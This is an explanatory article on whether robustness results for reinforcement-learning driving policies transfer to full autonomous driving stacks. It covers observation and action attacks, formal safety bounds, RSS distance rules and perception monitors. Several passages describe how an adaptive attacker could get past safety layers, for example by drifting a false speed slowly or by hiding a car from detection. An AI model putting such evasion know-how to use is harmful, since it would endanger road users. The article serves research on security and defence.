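# Do Reinforcement Learning Attack and Defence Results Carry Over to Autonomous Driving Systems?

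## What robustness studies test and what a driving system contains

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to score better next time. Engineers use it to produce programs that drive cars. The central part of such a program is its *policy*, the learned function that turns the car's observations into a driving action or a planned path.

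Researchers have shown in simulators that small, deliberate changes to the input of a policy of this kind can make it drive into another car, and they have developed training methods that reduce the damage. A car on a public road also has sensors and software that interprets their signals, and it may have other software that checks or overrules the policy's decisions. The whole chain of hardware and software, from the sensors to the steering and brakes, is the *driving stack*. To judge whether a result about a policy also holds for the driving stack, one has to know exactly what the studies disturb and what they leave out.

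### One car following another

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 m behind another car at the same speed. When the car ahead brakes, the car behind has to detect this and brake too.

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, give the standard vocabulary for such a situation. The *state* is the set of true values that describe the road, such as the gap of 20 m and the speeds. The *observation* is what reaches the car through its sensors, and it may differ from the state, as when the car measures the gap as 20.4 m. The *action* is what the car does next, here some amount of braking or acceleration. The *reward* is the score for that action. During training, the policy learns to choose actions with a high *return*, which is the sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number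 between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A typical robustness study defines these terms very simply. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the policy observes 26 numbers. Two are the car's own speed and heading. The other 24 give the distance, orientation, speed and direction of travel of the nearest vehicle within 200 m in each of six directions. The action is a single number between −1 and 1 that sets the acceleration, so the policy does not control the steering. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by the top speed, minus 1 if the car crashes.

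A crash lowers a policy's total reward mainly by ending the drive. The penalty itself is only 1 point, the same amount that one step at full speed earns. *Less is More* (2024), which uses the same reward and drives of at most 30 steps, reports that unattacked policies collect between about 25.6 and 27.3 points per drive. A policy that crashes at step 10 misses most of that reward.

### How an attacker can interfere

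An *observation attack* changes the policy's input without changing the road. For example, the car ahead may be braking while the input describes a situation in which holding speed looks right. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true state, the clean observation, and the disturbed observation, which is the clean one plus a small vector of changes. The observation is a list of numbers, and the paper notes that attacks on it are the most common digital kind because they are flexible and easy to carry out. Physical attacks, such as printed patterns that mislead a camera, are costly and depend on conditions like weather and light. This is a sensible reason for a researcher to prefer digital attacks, but it is not evidence that a criminal would find them easier.

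In an *action attack*, the policy receives accurate observations and chooses the correct action, but the attacker alters the command on its way to the vehicle. For example, the policy may command full braking while the vehicle receives a command to coast. *Less is More* includes such an attack as a benchmark for its own observation attack, but acknowledges that it is usually unrealistic because the attacker needs deeper access to the vehicle.

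*Hostile traffic* requires no access. Another road user tries to make the car fail, for example by cutting into the 20 m gap and stopping. Every number the policy receives is correct, but the situation is difficult to handle.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Demontis and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the learned policy, *grey-box* if the attacker knows some of it, and *black-box* if the attacker knows nothing. White-box access is often unrealistic, but it lets a designer look for the worst case. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) uses a second learned program to monitor the drive and choose when to attack and which acceleration the victim should be pushed toward. The Basic Iterative Method then alters the input in 50 small steps to move the output of the victim's policy toward that acceleration. Each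 step follows the gradient, the direction in which the output responds most strongly, and calculating it normally requires access to the inside of the network.

*Less is More* describes its attacker as black-box because the attacker sees only the policy's observations and actions, but that access alone makes the attacker grey-box by the survey's definition. The study also generates its disturbances with two gradient methods, which is hard to reconcile with the black-box label unless the gradients come from a *surrogate*, a copy that the attacker trains to imitate the victim policy.

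Every study also sets a *perturbation budget*, a limit on how large or how frequent the disturbances may be. *Sharpening the Spear* lets the attacker change all the input numbers at once, but each by at most 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the experiment. The attacker may do this at most 4 or 7 times in a drive of up to 30 steps.

What either limit allows on the road depends on the driving software. If the software divides distances by 200 m before passing them to the policy, a shift of 0.05 represents 10 m, half the 20 m gap in the example. If it passes distances in metres, the same shift represents 5 cm. The effect of limiting the number of attacks depends on how often the policy makes a decision. If both cars brake from 15 m/s at 7.6 m/s², the limit in this simulator, the car behind hits the car in front only if it starts braking more than 1.33 seconds late. An attacker who can delay the reaction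 only while an attack is active needs two attacks if the policy decides once a second, and fourteen if it decides ten times a second. A limit of four attacks would therefore prevent the collision only at the faster rate.

The main defence in this field is *adversarial training*, in which the policy learns to cope with an attacker that disturbs it during training. Its effect depends heavily on the attacker's objective. Earlier methods often set up a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the policy loses. Wei and colleagues object that such an attacker can earn reward by making the car slow or uncomfortable, and may never learn to cause a crash, so they reward their attacker only for safety-critical failures. Fixed attacks are also an easier test of a defence than an *adaptive attacker*, which uses knowledge of the defence or the rest of the stack to design its attack.

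### One frame through the stack

Demontis and colleagues warn against considering the learned driver separately from its vehicle, and divide the vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. The table divides it more finely to show where each attack enters. It follows one moment of the example, just after the brake lights of the car ahead come on. At ten frames a second, the following car travels 1.5 m between frames.

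| Stage | What happens to the frame | Where an attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar record the car ahead as pixels, points and echoes | Physical observation attacks: a printed pattern on the car ahead, false light or radio signals |
| Perception | The *perception module* turns the signals into an estimate: a car, 20 m ahead, same lane | Errors planted at the sensors take effect here |
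| Tracking | Software links the estimate to earlier frames and works out how fast the gap is closing | A false value that lasts one frame may disappear here |
| Prediction | Software forecasts where the car ahead will be over the next few seconds | Hostile traffic exploits behaviour that the forecast misses |
| Planning | The policy chooses an acceleration or a path | The digital observation attacks of most simulator studies overwrite the input to this stage |
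| Safety layer | A component separate from the policy checks, limits or overrides the plan | An adaptive attacker looks for dangerous plans that pass the check |
| Control | Software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands | Action attacks alter the commands |

Wei and colleagues' set-up lacks most of what this table lists. The simulator supplies the 26 numbers directly, without perception or tracking, and the chosen acceleration goes straight to the simulated car. An attacker on a real road would need another way to get the same false numbers into the policy. They could deceive the sensors precisely enough that perception and tracking produce those numbers, or break into the vehicle's software and write them there. An attacker with that much access to the software might prefer to attack the brakes instead.

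The effect of an action attack also depends on where in the control pipeline it occurs. A safety layer can still reject a command that the attacker changes before the layer checks it, but not one changed after the check.

These differences call for two measures of success. A *component-level success* means that the attack made one model give a wrong output, for example by making the perception module miss the car ahead or the policy choose to accelerate. A *system-level failure* means that the vehicle did something unsafe or unlawful, such as colliding, leaving its lane or passing a stop line. Only a *closed-loop* test, in which the vehicle's actions change what it observes next, can show whether a component-level success leads to a system-level failure. An *open-loop* test replays a recording that the model's outputs cannot change, so a wrong output neither causes a crash nor gets corrected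 a moment later. The simulator studies above are closed-loop and count collisions, but they do not include the rest of the system.

A driving stack also needs a *fallback manoeuvre*, such as slowing down or stopping in a safe place, for when it detects that its driving policy may be unreliable. The policies in these studies have no fallback, so a policy misled by an attack keeps driving.

### Twenty-six numbers and forty million

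Studies and vehicles differ most in their inputs. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes driving data from a rig of seven cameras that record 1080p video at 30 frames a second, according to *LLM Info*, NVIDIA's fact sheet on its driving models. One set of frames from such a rig holds 7 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 colour values, or about 43.5 million numbers. A driving model may well work on smaller images than these raw recordings, but its input would still contain far more than 26 numbers.

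Pixel inputs make a system easier to attack when the attacker can change every pixel, because there are many more places to hide a disturbance. But an attacker with a printed pattern controls only the part of the image that the pattern covers, and that part grows, shrinks and tilts as the cars move.

Each number in the short list has a specific meaning, but an attacker who can edit the list may report a larger gap without changing anything else, even if the result is physically incoherent. For example, the reported gap can widen from one step to the next while the reported speeds imply that it is closing. A tracker that compares frames might detect this. Perception can also fail in ways that no small budget allows. If the module misses the car ahead, the policy receives an empty road, which is a far larger change than 0.05 on any scale. A budget on the 26 numbers therefore sets neither an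 upper nor a lower limit on the errors that a real perception module would pass on.

### Where reinforcement learning sits in 2026

The policies in the simulator studies are small and learn quickly. Those in *Sharpening the Spear* trained for 14,000 steps, equivalent to fewer than 470 full-length drives. Companies instead apply reinforcement learning to a large model that has already learned from vast amounts of recorded driving.

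*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* outlines the system used by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States. An encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar signals into objects and learned numerical summaries. A slower vision-language model, which can interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, adds further information. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. During training, Waymo uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the system receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo *distils* them by training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of the large "teacher". In the car, a separate validation layer verifies the paths that the student generates.

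Many safety layers are lists of fixed rules, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the company's as a "separate, AI-based safety system". It checks every proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic law, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. A safety layer can therefore be partly learned, and the attacks in this field exploit learned components.

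According to Waymo, the decoder that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. The validation layer can use such signals to catch a bad plan made from accurate information. Its ability to catch a reasonable plan made from false information depends on whether it has another source of information about the road, which Waymo's outline does not specify.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told the outlet that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. The design matters here because a purely end-to-end system does not need to contain a list of 26 numbers that an attacker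 could overwrite.

NVIDIA supplies driving technology to carmakers and offers reinforcement learning as a tool. Its Alpamayo models take in camera video and produce a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, along with a written explanation. NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* documents a framework that developers can use to improve one of these models, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. At each tick, the simulator sends the model camera images, the car's own motion and the route, the model returns a path, and the simulator moves the car. The starter reward in NVIDIA's tutorial adds 1 for each unit of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road, and a small amount for distance from the path that a real car drove. This reward gives crashes more weight than the reward in the simulator studies does, and it gives the policy a human example to stay close to.

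Researchers have attacked Alpamayo models directly, but the published models do not run in cars. They are teachers in Waymo's sense, and a vehicle would run a distilled student, according to NVIDIA's fact sheet. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such students around late 2026 or early 2027. An NVIDIA product page states that Alpamayo "is deployed" on its in-car software, but this is best read as referring to the student. One has to test whether a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses, or any robustness the teacher gained from training.

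For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA describes an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving and "a parallel classical safety stack". In a January 2026 keynote at the CES trade fair, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang explained that the two stacks run at the same time and a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. Alpamayo, the AI stack, drives when the evaluator's confidence that it can handle the situation is high enough. Otherwise, control passes to the simpler classical stack, which NVIDIA built to be fully traceable.

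Unlike Waymo's layer, which checks a proposed path, NVIDIA's evaluator chooses which stack drives, as Huang describes it. The classical stack is a complete alternative that, according to NVIDIA, provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. If it really senses the car ahead by separate means, an attack that fools the AI stack may leave it unaffected. But it helps only once the evaluator hands over control, and an attack that makes the AI stack wrong while leaving the evaluator's confidence in it high would not trigger the switch. The CLA's system is level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so the person at the wheel must also supervise it and keep watching the road, whereas Waymo's taxis operate at level 4 with nobody at the wheel.

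### Three questions inside "transfer"

People who ask whether robustness results "transfer" to real vehicles may have any of three things in mind, and the answers can differ.

*Attack transfer* means that an attack on the policy still causes a system-level failure. Suppose an observation attack makes the policy hold its speed while the car ahead brakes. If the safety layer measures the gap by radar and the attacker has not tampered with the radar, the car brakes and the attack fails. If the safety layer uses the same false gap as the policy, the car crashes. The stack can also fail in ways the original study did not count. For example, a disturbance may make the policy brake hard when the road ahead is empty. If the attacker's reward counts only the car's own collisions at that step, this disturbance scores nothing, yet the car may be hit from behind a moment later.

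*Defence transfer* is about whether a protective method still helps once the policy is part of a driving stack. It is easy to count the same benefit twice when the defence and another part of the stack prevent the same crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an undefended policy crashes in 40 of 100 attacked drives and a defended one crashes in only 20 of those 40. Now add a safety layer that prevents 35 of the original 40 crashes, including all 20 that the defence prevents. Five crashes remain with either policy, so the defence prevents no additional crashes. Any drawbacks of the defence remain, though. If the defended policy drives more timidly, passengers notice it on every trip, whether or not there is an attack. A fair test therefore runs both policies in the same stack, with and without the attacker.

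The weakest requirement is *ranking transfer*, which means that the better method in the simulator is also the better one in the vehicle. An engineer choosing between two training methods may need only this, even if the simulator's collision rates don't hold on the road. Studies like that of Wei and colleagues rank methods by collision rate under attack, so a ranking that transfers may be the most useful result they could offer. But the ranking may not transfer, because a method that copes best with small shifts in 26 numbers may cope worst with a car that vanishes from perception for half a second. To find out, researchers would have to test several methods both on the bare policy and in the full stack. The attacks would have to be strong enough that some drives in the full stack still fail, since all methods would tie if the safety layer stopped every crash.

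## What the mathematical guarantees assume

A proof can cover every disturbance in a stated set, including those nobody has thought of, while an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A proven limit on the damage would therefore also hold in a real vehicle that meets the proof's assumptions. Researchers have proved such limits for learned policies and for safety layers. Most of these proofs assume that the error in the system's perception of the road never exceeds a known amount, which is hard to ensure in real driving.

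### A policy that sees a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) precisely define the observation attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Their *state-adversarial* version adds an attacker that, when the true state is s, shows the policy some state from a set B(s). The policy chooses an action for the state it sees, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

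B(s) expresses a perturbation budget mathematically, and the researcher has to choose it. In the car-following example, it might contain every gap from 19 to 21 m when the true gap is 20 m. Zhang and colleagues intend it to contain states close to the true one, such as those within a sensor's measurement error. Their attacker may act at every step, so a proven limit also covers weaker attackers, such as the one in *Sharpening the Spear*, who may attack only a few times per drive.

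For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker gains what the policy loses. Finding the best policy under attack is harder, and there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show this with a world of three states and two actions. The first action earns a reward only in states 2 and 3, and the second only in state 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best policy without an attacker collects a return of 100 from any state. If an attacker can report any state as any other, the same policy collects 0, because the attacker always reports a state that leads it to take the wrong action. A policy that chooses at random collects 50 from every state, with or without the attacker. One that always takes the first action collects 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. A designer therefore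 has to decide which situations matter most.

### What the bound is worth

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an attack can cost. For every state,

loss ≤ 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D.

Here R is the size of the largest reward for a single step, and D measures how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities. D is the largest *total variation distance* between those probabilities in any state s and in any state from B(s). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same set of actions. For example, if a policy brakes with probability 0.95 at the true gap and 0.94 at the false one, and otherwise coasts, the distance is 0.01.

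The theorem guarantees little even for this policy, which looks very robust. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bracket equals 9,901 and the theorem limits the loss to about 198R. But the discounted rewards of any policy add up to between −100R and 100R, so no attack could cause a loss of more than 200R anyway. The theorem's limit is only 1% lower. If rewards are never negative, no attack could cause a loss of more than 100R, and the theorem adds nothing.

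Even the 1% appears to come from a slip in the proof. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) provides the result that the proof relies on, which bounds the difference in return between two policies by a sum of two terms. Achiam and colleagues divide the first term by 1 − γ, but Zhang and colleagues omit this division. Restoring it makes the bound 2RD/(1 − γ)², which is exactly 200R in the example. In general, the corrected bound is tighter than the trivial one only if D is smaller than 1 − γ.

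Only part of this weakness comes from the proof technique. Suppose every step gives a reward of R until the policy takes one wrong action, and every step after that gives −R. If the attack causes the wrong action with a probability of 1% per step, the expected loss is about 100R, half of the trivial limit. No attack with D = 0.01 can do more damage. The case is quite realistic, since a single crash ruins the rest of the drive. At ten decisions a second, a 1% chance per step means a crash after about ten seconds on average.

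A useful guarantee would therefore need a much smaller D, but when a policy sets an acceleration, even a small change in its output can make D large. Many such policies draw the acceleration from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the observation. Under the definition of total variation used in the bound, shifting the mean by 2.5% of the standard deviation gives D = 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, D stays within 0.01 only if the attacker shifts the mean by no more than 0.0025. For a deterministic policy, any change in the acceleration gives D = 1, so Zhang and colleagues analyse a version with added random noise.

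The bound also compares the policy's performance under attack only with its own performance without one. The random policy in the three-state world has D = 0 and loses nothing under attack because it ignores its input. A car that ignored the gap would be just as robust. A small D requires the policy to act almost identically for all states in B(s), which is reasonable if their gaps range from 19 to 21 m. If the gaps range from 10 to 30 m, a policy with a small D must either brake needlessly at 30 m or fail to brake at 10 m.

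The theorem has served mainly to motivate a training method. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever a disturbed observation changes the action distribution, and they report better scores under attack in games and simulated control tasks. Those scores are experimental evidence and don't follow from the bound. The penalty applies to states that the policy visits in training, whereas D is a maximum over all states. One of their two ways of computing the penalty also searches for bad disturbances but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

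### Certification that starts from the image

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, object to guarantees about return because return mixes safety with efficiency. They argue that attacks are rare, and that when one happens, what matters is whether the car crashes, not whether it arrives late. They also note that a crash has to be defined by the vehicles' actual positions rather than by pixels.

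In their policy, a perception network predicts the state, meaning the positions of the nearest vehicles, from an image, and a second network chooses an action for that predicted state. This is the closest to a driving stack of the formal settings for learned policies discussed here. The attacker changes the image, the error passes through the perception network to the second network, and the proof concerns the vehicles' true positions.

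The certification method asks whether an attacker with a given pixel budget could cause a crash within a fixed number of steps. It begins in a known state and repeats the following procedure:

1. It calculates a range that must contain the perception network's output, whatever the attacker does within the budget. For instance, the predicted gap might lie anywhere between 18 and 23 m.
2. It calculates which actions the policy could choose for any state in that range. Perhaps the policy could slow down or hold its speed, but could not accelerate.
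3. It simulates each of these actions from the true state, obtains the next true state and its image, and starts again from there.

The result is a tree of possible drives. If none of them reaches an unsafe state, the method certifies the budget and tries a larger one. If the calculated ranges are correct, the certified budget is never larger than the largest one the policy can withstand.

Such a tree could grow enormously, but most disturbances within a small budget do not change the chosen action. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the method explored less than 5% of the tree in all cases, and less than one part in 100,000 when it looked 15 steps ahead. It gave no meaningful certificate for policies trained without attacks or with a standard form of adversarial training. The most consistent results came from a training method that trained the whole chain against attacks, then trained the perception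 network further in the same way.

This certificate is much more informative than a bound on return. It also does not require a guess for B(s), because the method calculates the range of predicted states for the specific networks being tested. But the calculation needs a simulator that can produce the next state and the next image for every branch. In the highway scenario, the other vehicles keep a constant speed, so each action has only one outcome. On a real road, the car ahead may brake, continue or change lanes after each action, and the certificate would have to cover all these possibilities.

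The 15-step horizon is also short. At ten decisions a second, it lasts 1.5 seconds, while a car braking from 15 m/s at 4 m/s² needs 3.75 seconds to stop. The adversarial training in these tests used changes of one to three brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, far smaller than a printed pattern would cause.

A less obvious limitation is that the perception network always outputs positions for the two nearest vehicles, so it can put a car in the wrong place but cannot indicate that there is no car.

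### Shields and barrier functions

An engineer can place a safety layer after a learned policy and prove properties of the layer instead of the policy. This is often easier, because the layer can be a short rule even when the policy is a large network.

A *shield* is one such layer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time, and generate the shield from it automatically. The shield can act before the policy decides, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or afterwards, by replacing any action that would violate the requirement.

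*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a related method. Engineers describe the vehicle and its surroundings in a logic for continuous motion, prove which control choices are safe under that description, and use software to turn the proof into a monitor that checks each action while the system runs.

If the proof is correct and the description fits the real vehicle, the shield stops every unsafe action, including those an attacker provoked. But if the shield receives the same false gap as the policy, it may list a fatal action as safe.

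*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem directly. A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to every state, and the state counts as safe if the number is zero or more. For the following car, h could be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the minimum safe gap at the current speeds. The layer allows h to fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. For example, the layer might let h fall by at most h metres per second, so that the margin could shrink at up to 6 m/s with 6 m to spare but at only 1 m/s with 1 m to spare.

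At each moment, the layer takes the command that the policy proposes and finds the closest one that obeys the rule. An ordinary barrier function needs the exact state for this. Dean and colleagues assume instead that the estimated state differs from the true one by at most a known amount ε, and they tighten the rule by a margin proportional to ε. Part of this margin grows with the strength of the command, because an error in the state also makes the command's effect uncertain. When ε is zero, the rule is the ordinary one. When ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. In such cases, engineers often let the layer break the rule slightly at a penalty, but then the strict guarantee no longer applies.

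Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its balance. In one test, a network-like model trained on 800 labelled examples estimated the vehicle's position and tilt from camera images. The Segway left the safe region with the ordinary layer but stayed inside it with the tightened one, which assumed an error of at most 0.2. The largest error during that successful run was 0.201, so the run slightly violated the theorem's assumptions.

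Traffic would break these assumptions by a much wider margin. The theory requires each measurement to correspond to exactly one true state, but a camera can record the same image whether or not a child is standing behind a parked van. The theory also requires a limit on the error in every state, while machine learning research usually studies average errors, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge. A safety proof has to cover rare scenes, where a module that is typically accurate to 20 cm may be 20 m off.

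They do derive such a limit for some learned models, provided the training data contain enough examples close to every state in the safe region. But the limit depends on the link between a real scene and the camera's image of it, and an attacker who alters the image breaks that link.

### The minimum following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules written specifically for road traffic and developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. The car may still be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them from hitting it.

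The simplest rule concerns the gap to the car ahead. Let u be the car's own speed and v the speed of the car ahead. The minimum gap is

d = uρ + aρ²/2 + (u + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The formula describes a worst case. The car ahead brakes at B, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The car behind needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at a, and then brakes at no less than b until it stops. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

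For the two cars at 15 m/s, take ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 7.5 + 0.25 m and may reach 16 m/s. It then covers another 32 m while braking. The car ahead covers 14.06 m while braking. The minimum gap is therefore 39.75 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must begin the *proper response*, which here means starting to brake within the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. A collision can only happen after the gap first becomes too short, and the proper response, begun at that moment, stops the car in time.

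A rule of this kind can determine which of two controllers drives the car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the normal controller, however complex, drives while the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response, then hands control back once the condition holds again with some margin. The proof needs no assumption about how the normal controller works, which makes the arrangement attractive for a learned policy.

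The guarantee depends on correct values for the gap and the speeds. If perception overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 3 m/s, the formula gives that car a stopping distance of 20.25 m, and the minimum gap falls to 19.5 m. The safety layer then treats the 20 m gap in the running example as safe, although with accurate measurements it would make the car drop back.

If the car ahead brakes fully from a gap of 19.5 m and everything else follows the worst case, the car behind hits it at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. But the worst case assumes that the car behind brakes rather gently, at 4 m/s². At 5 m/s², it would stop in time. A false speed therefore invalidates the proof but doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because slack in the other assumptions may absorb the error. An engineer can't rely on that slack, though, because it may already be used up on a wet road.

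The effect of a speed error also grows with speed, because the formula squares v. An overestimate of 3 m/s removes 6.2 m from the minimum gap at 15 m/s and 11.8 m at 30 m/s.

### A missing car is not a small error

A formula can at least account for an error of 3 m/s, but inaccurate measurement is only one of the kinds of sensing error that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list. A system can also miss an object, report one that does not exist, or misread what an object means, for example by confusing the colours of a traffic light.

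RSS checks the car against each surrounding vehicle separately. Each check gives a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest. This keeps the calculation fast, but a vehicle that perception misses produces no limit. If perception misses the vehicle ahead, RSS does not apply the distance rule to it, and the car is free to accelerate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which a missed detection leads the planner to treat an unsafe state as safe.

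Choosing a larger ε does not fix the barrier-function approach either. If the sensors reach 200 m and perception may miss a car 20 m away, the "error" in the distance to the nearest car can be as large as 180 m. Almost no command except stopping would be safe for every state within that range.

The longer the car ahead is missing from the layer's list, the larger the gap needed for safety. Suppose it vanishes just as it starts to brake and reappears half a second later. This has the same effect as adding half a second to the response time, and with ρ = 1 s the formula gives a minimum gap of 38.1 m. A gap of 25.7 m, which the layer had correctly accepted, is now 12.4 m too short.

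*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a matching result from simulated car-following. The share of drives without a collision rose as perception detected the car ahead more often, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest interval without a detection had a much stronger effect. A module that misses every tenth frame has the same detection rate as one that misses every frame for one second in every ten, but the second is far more dangerous.

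Limiting the attacker's changes to the image generally doesn't limit these errors, because a typical detector reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. When the confidence is just above the threshold, a change of one brightness level per pixel can remove the car from the list, while a much larger change elsewhere in the image may have no effect. Wu and colleagues' method calculates which predicted states are possible under a given limit on pixel changes, but only for networks that always report the same number of cars. For a detector that reports a varying number, the calculation might return a set that contains both a road with a car at 20 m and an empty road. The set would be correct, but a safety layer could act on it only by braking for every car it cannot rule out.

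Another way to handle uncertain perception is to use probabilities. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) summarises an extension of RSS in which the perception module outputs a confidence level for its picture of the road, which is used to calculate a minimum probability that the permitted actions are safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly accept a sensing system if it leads to nearly the best decision with high probability. They would measure that probability on recordings of human driving.

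Both approaches suit natural errors, but an attacker chooses disturbances deliberately rather than drawing them at random from recorded traffic. An attacker who can find the one pattern in a million that makes the module miss a car will use it every time, and the module may report high confidence in its wrong output.

### The price of larger margins

Defenders of formal rules can fairly reply that few perception errors matter, because a guarantee still holds when an error does not change the action the rule requires. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of an object 50 m to the side of the road. Missing it does no harm if the safety rule would have required the same action either way. The safety argument in *The missing link* (2021) likewise counts only hazardous misperceptions, such as missing a vehicle within 20 m.

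An engineer can also make the rule more cautious. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* recommends adding distance to allow for small sensor errors. For speed errors, the layer can subtract the largest expected error from the measured speed of the car ahead. The table applies the RSS formula to the running example, in which the actual speed of the car ahead is 15 m/s.

| What the safety layer assumes about the car ahead | Minimum gap |
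|---|---|
| 15 m/s, the true speed | 25.7 m |
| 18 m/s, an overestimate of 3 m/s | 19.5 m |
| 21 m/s, an overestimate of 6 m/s | 12.2 m |
| 12 m/s, a correct reading minus a margin of 3 m/s | 30.8 m |
| 0 m/s, as if it were standing still | 39.8 m |
| No car ahead | None |

A margin of 3 m/s adds about 5 m to the following distance on every drive, whether or not there is an attack. Even without any information about the other car's speed, a car that stays 39.8 m back is safe under the formula's other assumptions, because it could stop if the car ahead were already stationary. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that treating every car as stationary does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap.

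No margin helps in the last row, because the layer has no car on its list to keep a distance from. The equivalent precaution would be to assume an unseen vehicle wherever one might be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this for places hidden from view, such as a side road behind a building, and find that a car could never join the main road. They therefore let the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed. No such compromise is available for a vehicle that is in plain view but missing from the list, so the layer needs another source of information.

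In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) built a monitor at Intel Labs to check the perception data RSS relies on. One part compares the list of objects with a simple map of lidar returns to detect objects that the main system does not report. The other part checks whether each object's reported motion is physically plausible. The lidar check took 12 to 18 milliseconds on average, depending on the processor, which is fast enough for a vehicle that makes decisions ten times a second.

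Buerkle and colleagues consider position errors of about 1 m and speed errors of about 3 m/s typically critical. In the CARLA driving simulator, with their standard settings, the monitor reliably detected position errors above 0.7 m. It detected sudden speed errors above 2 m/s, but reliably detected constant ones only above 6 m/s. The 3 m/s overestimate in the worked example could therefore go undetected if it stayed constant. A constant overestimate just below 6 m/s could also go undetected, and would cut the minimum gap to little more than 12 m.

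The monitor predicts each object's next position from its reported speed and compares the prediction with the next measurement. Over a tenth of a second, a speed error of 3 m/s shifts the prediction by only 30 cm, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary measurement noise. Comparing positions over a longer interval would make the error easier to see but would delay the warning. In these tests, the researchers inserted faults without trying to evade the monitor. An adaptive attacker could raise the false speed gradually, so that no single step looks implausible.

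Protection against missed objects depends on the second sensor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. As a hypothetical example, if each misses a car once in 10,000 cases, both miss it at the same time only once in 100 million, provided they fail independently. Accidental faults may be nearly independent, but an attacker can target both sensors at once or software that they share. In Buerkle and colleagues' tests, the lidar check levelled off at detecting around 90% of position errors in busier scenes because other objects hid some vehicles from the lidar. A second sensor mounted in the same place would often have the same blind spots.

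The two subsystems will sometimes disagree, so the layer needs a rule for when to brake. If it brakes whenever either one reports a car, an attacker has to fool both to hide a real car but only one to create a phantom car. If it brakes only when both report one, a phantom is harder to create but a real car is easier to hide. Most engineers would choose the first rule, which protects against the collision in the running example but lets anyone who can fool a single sensor stop the car in traffic.

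## Simulator experiments that attack the driving policy alone

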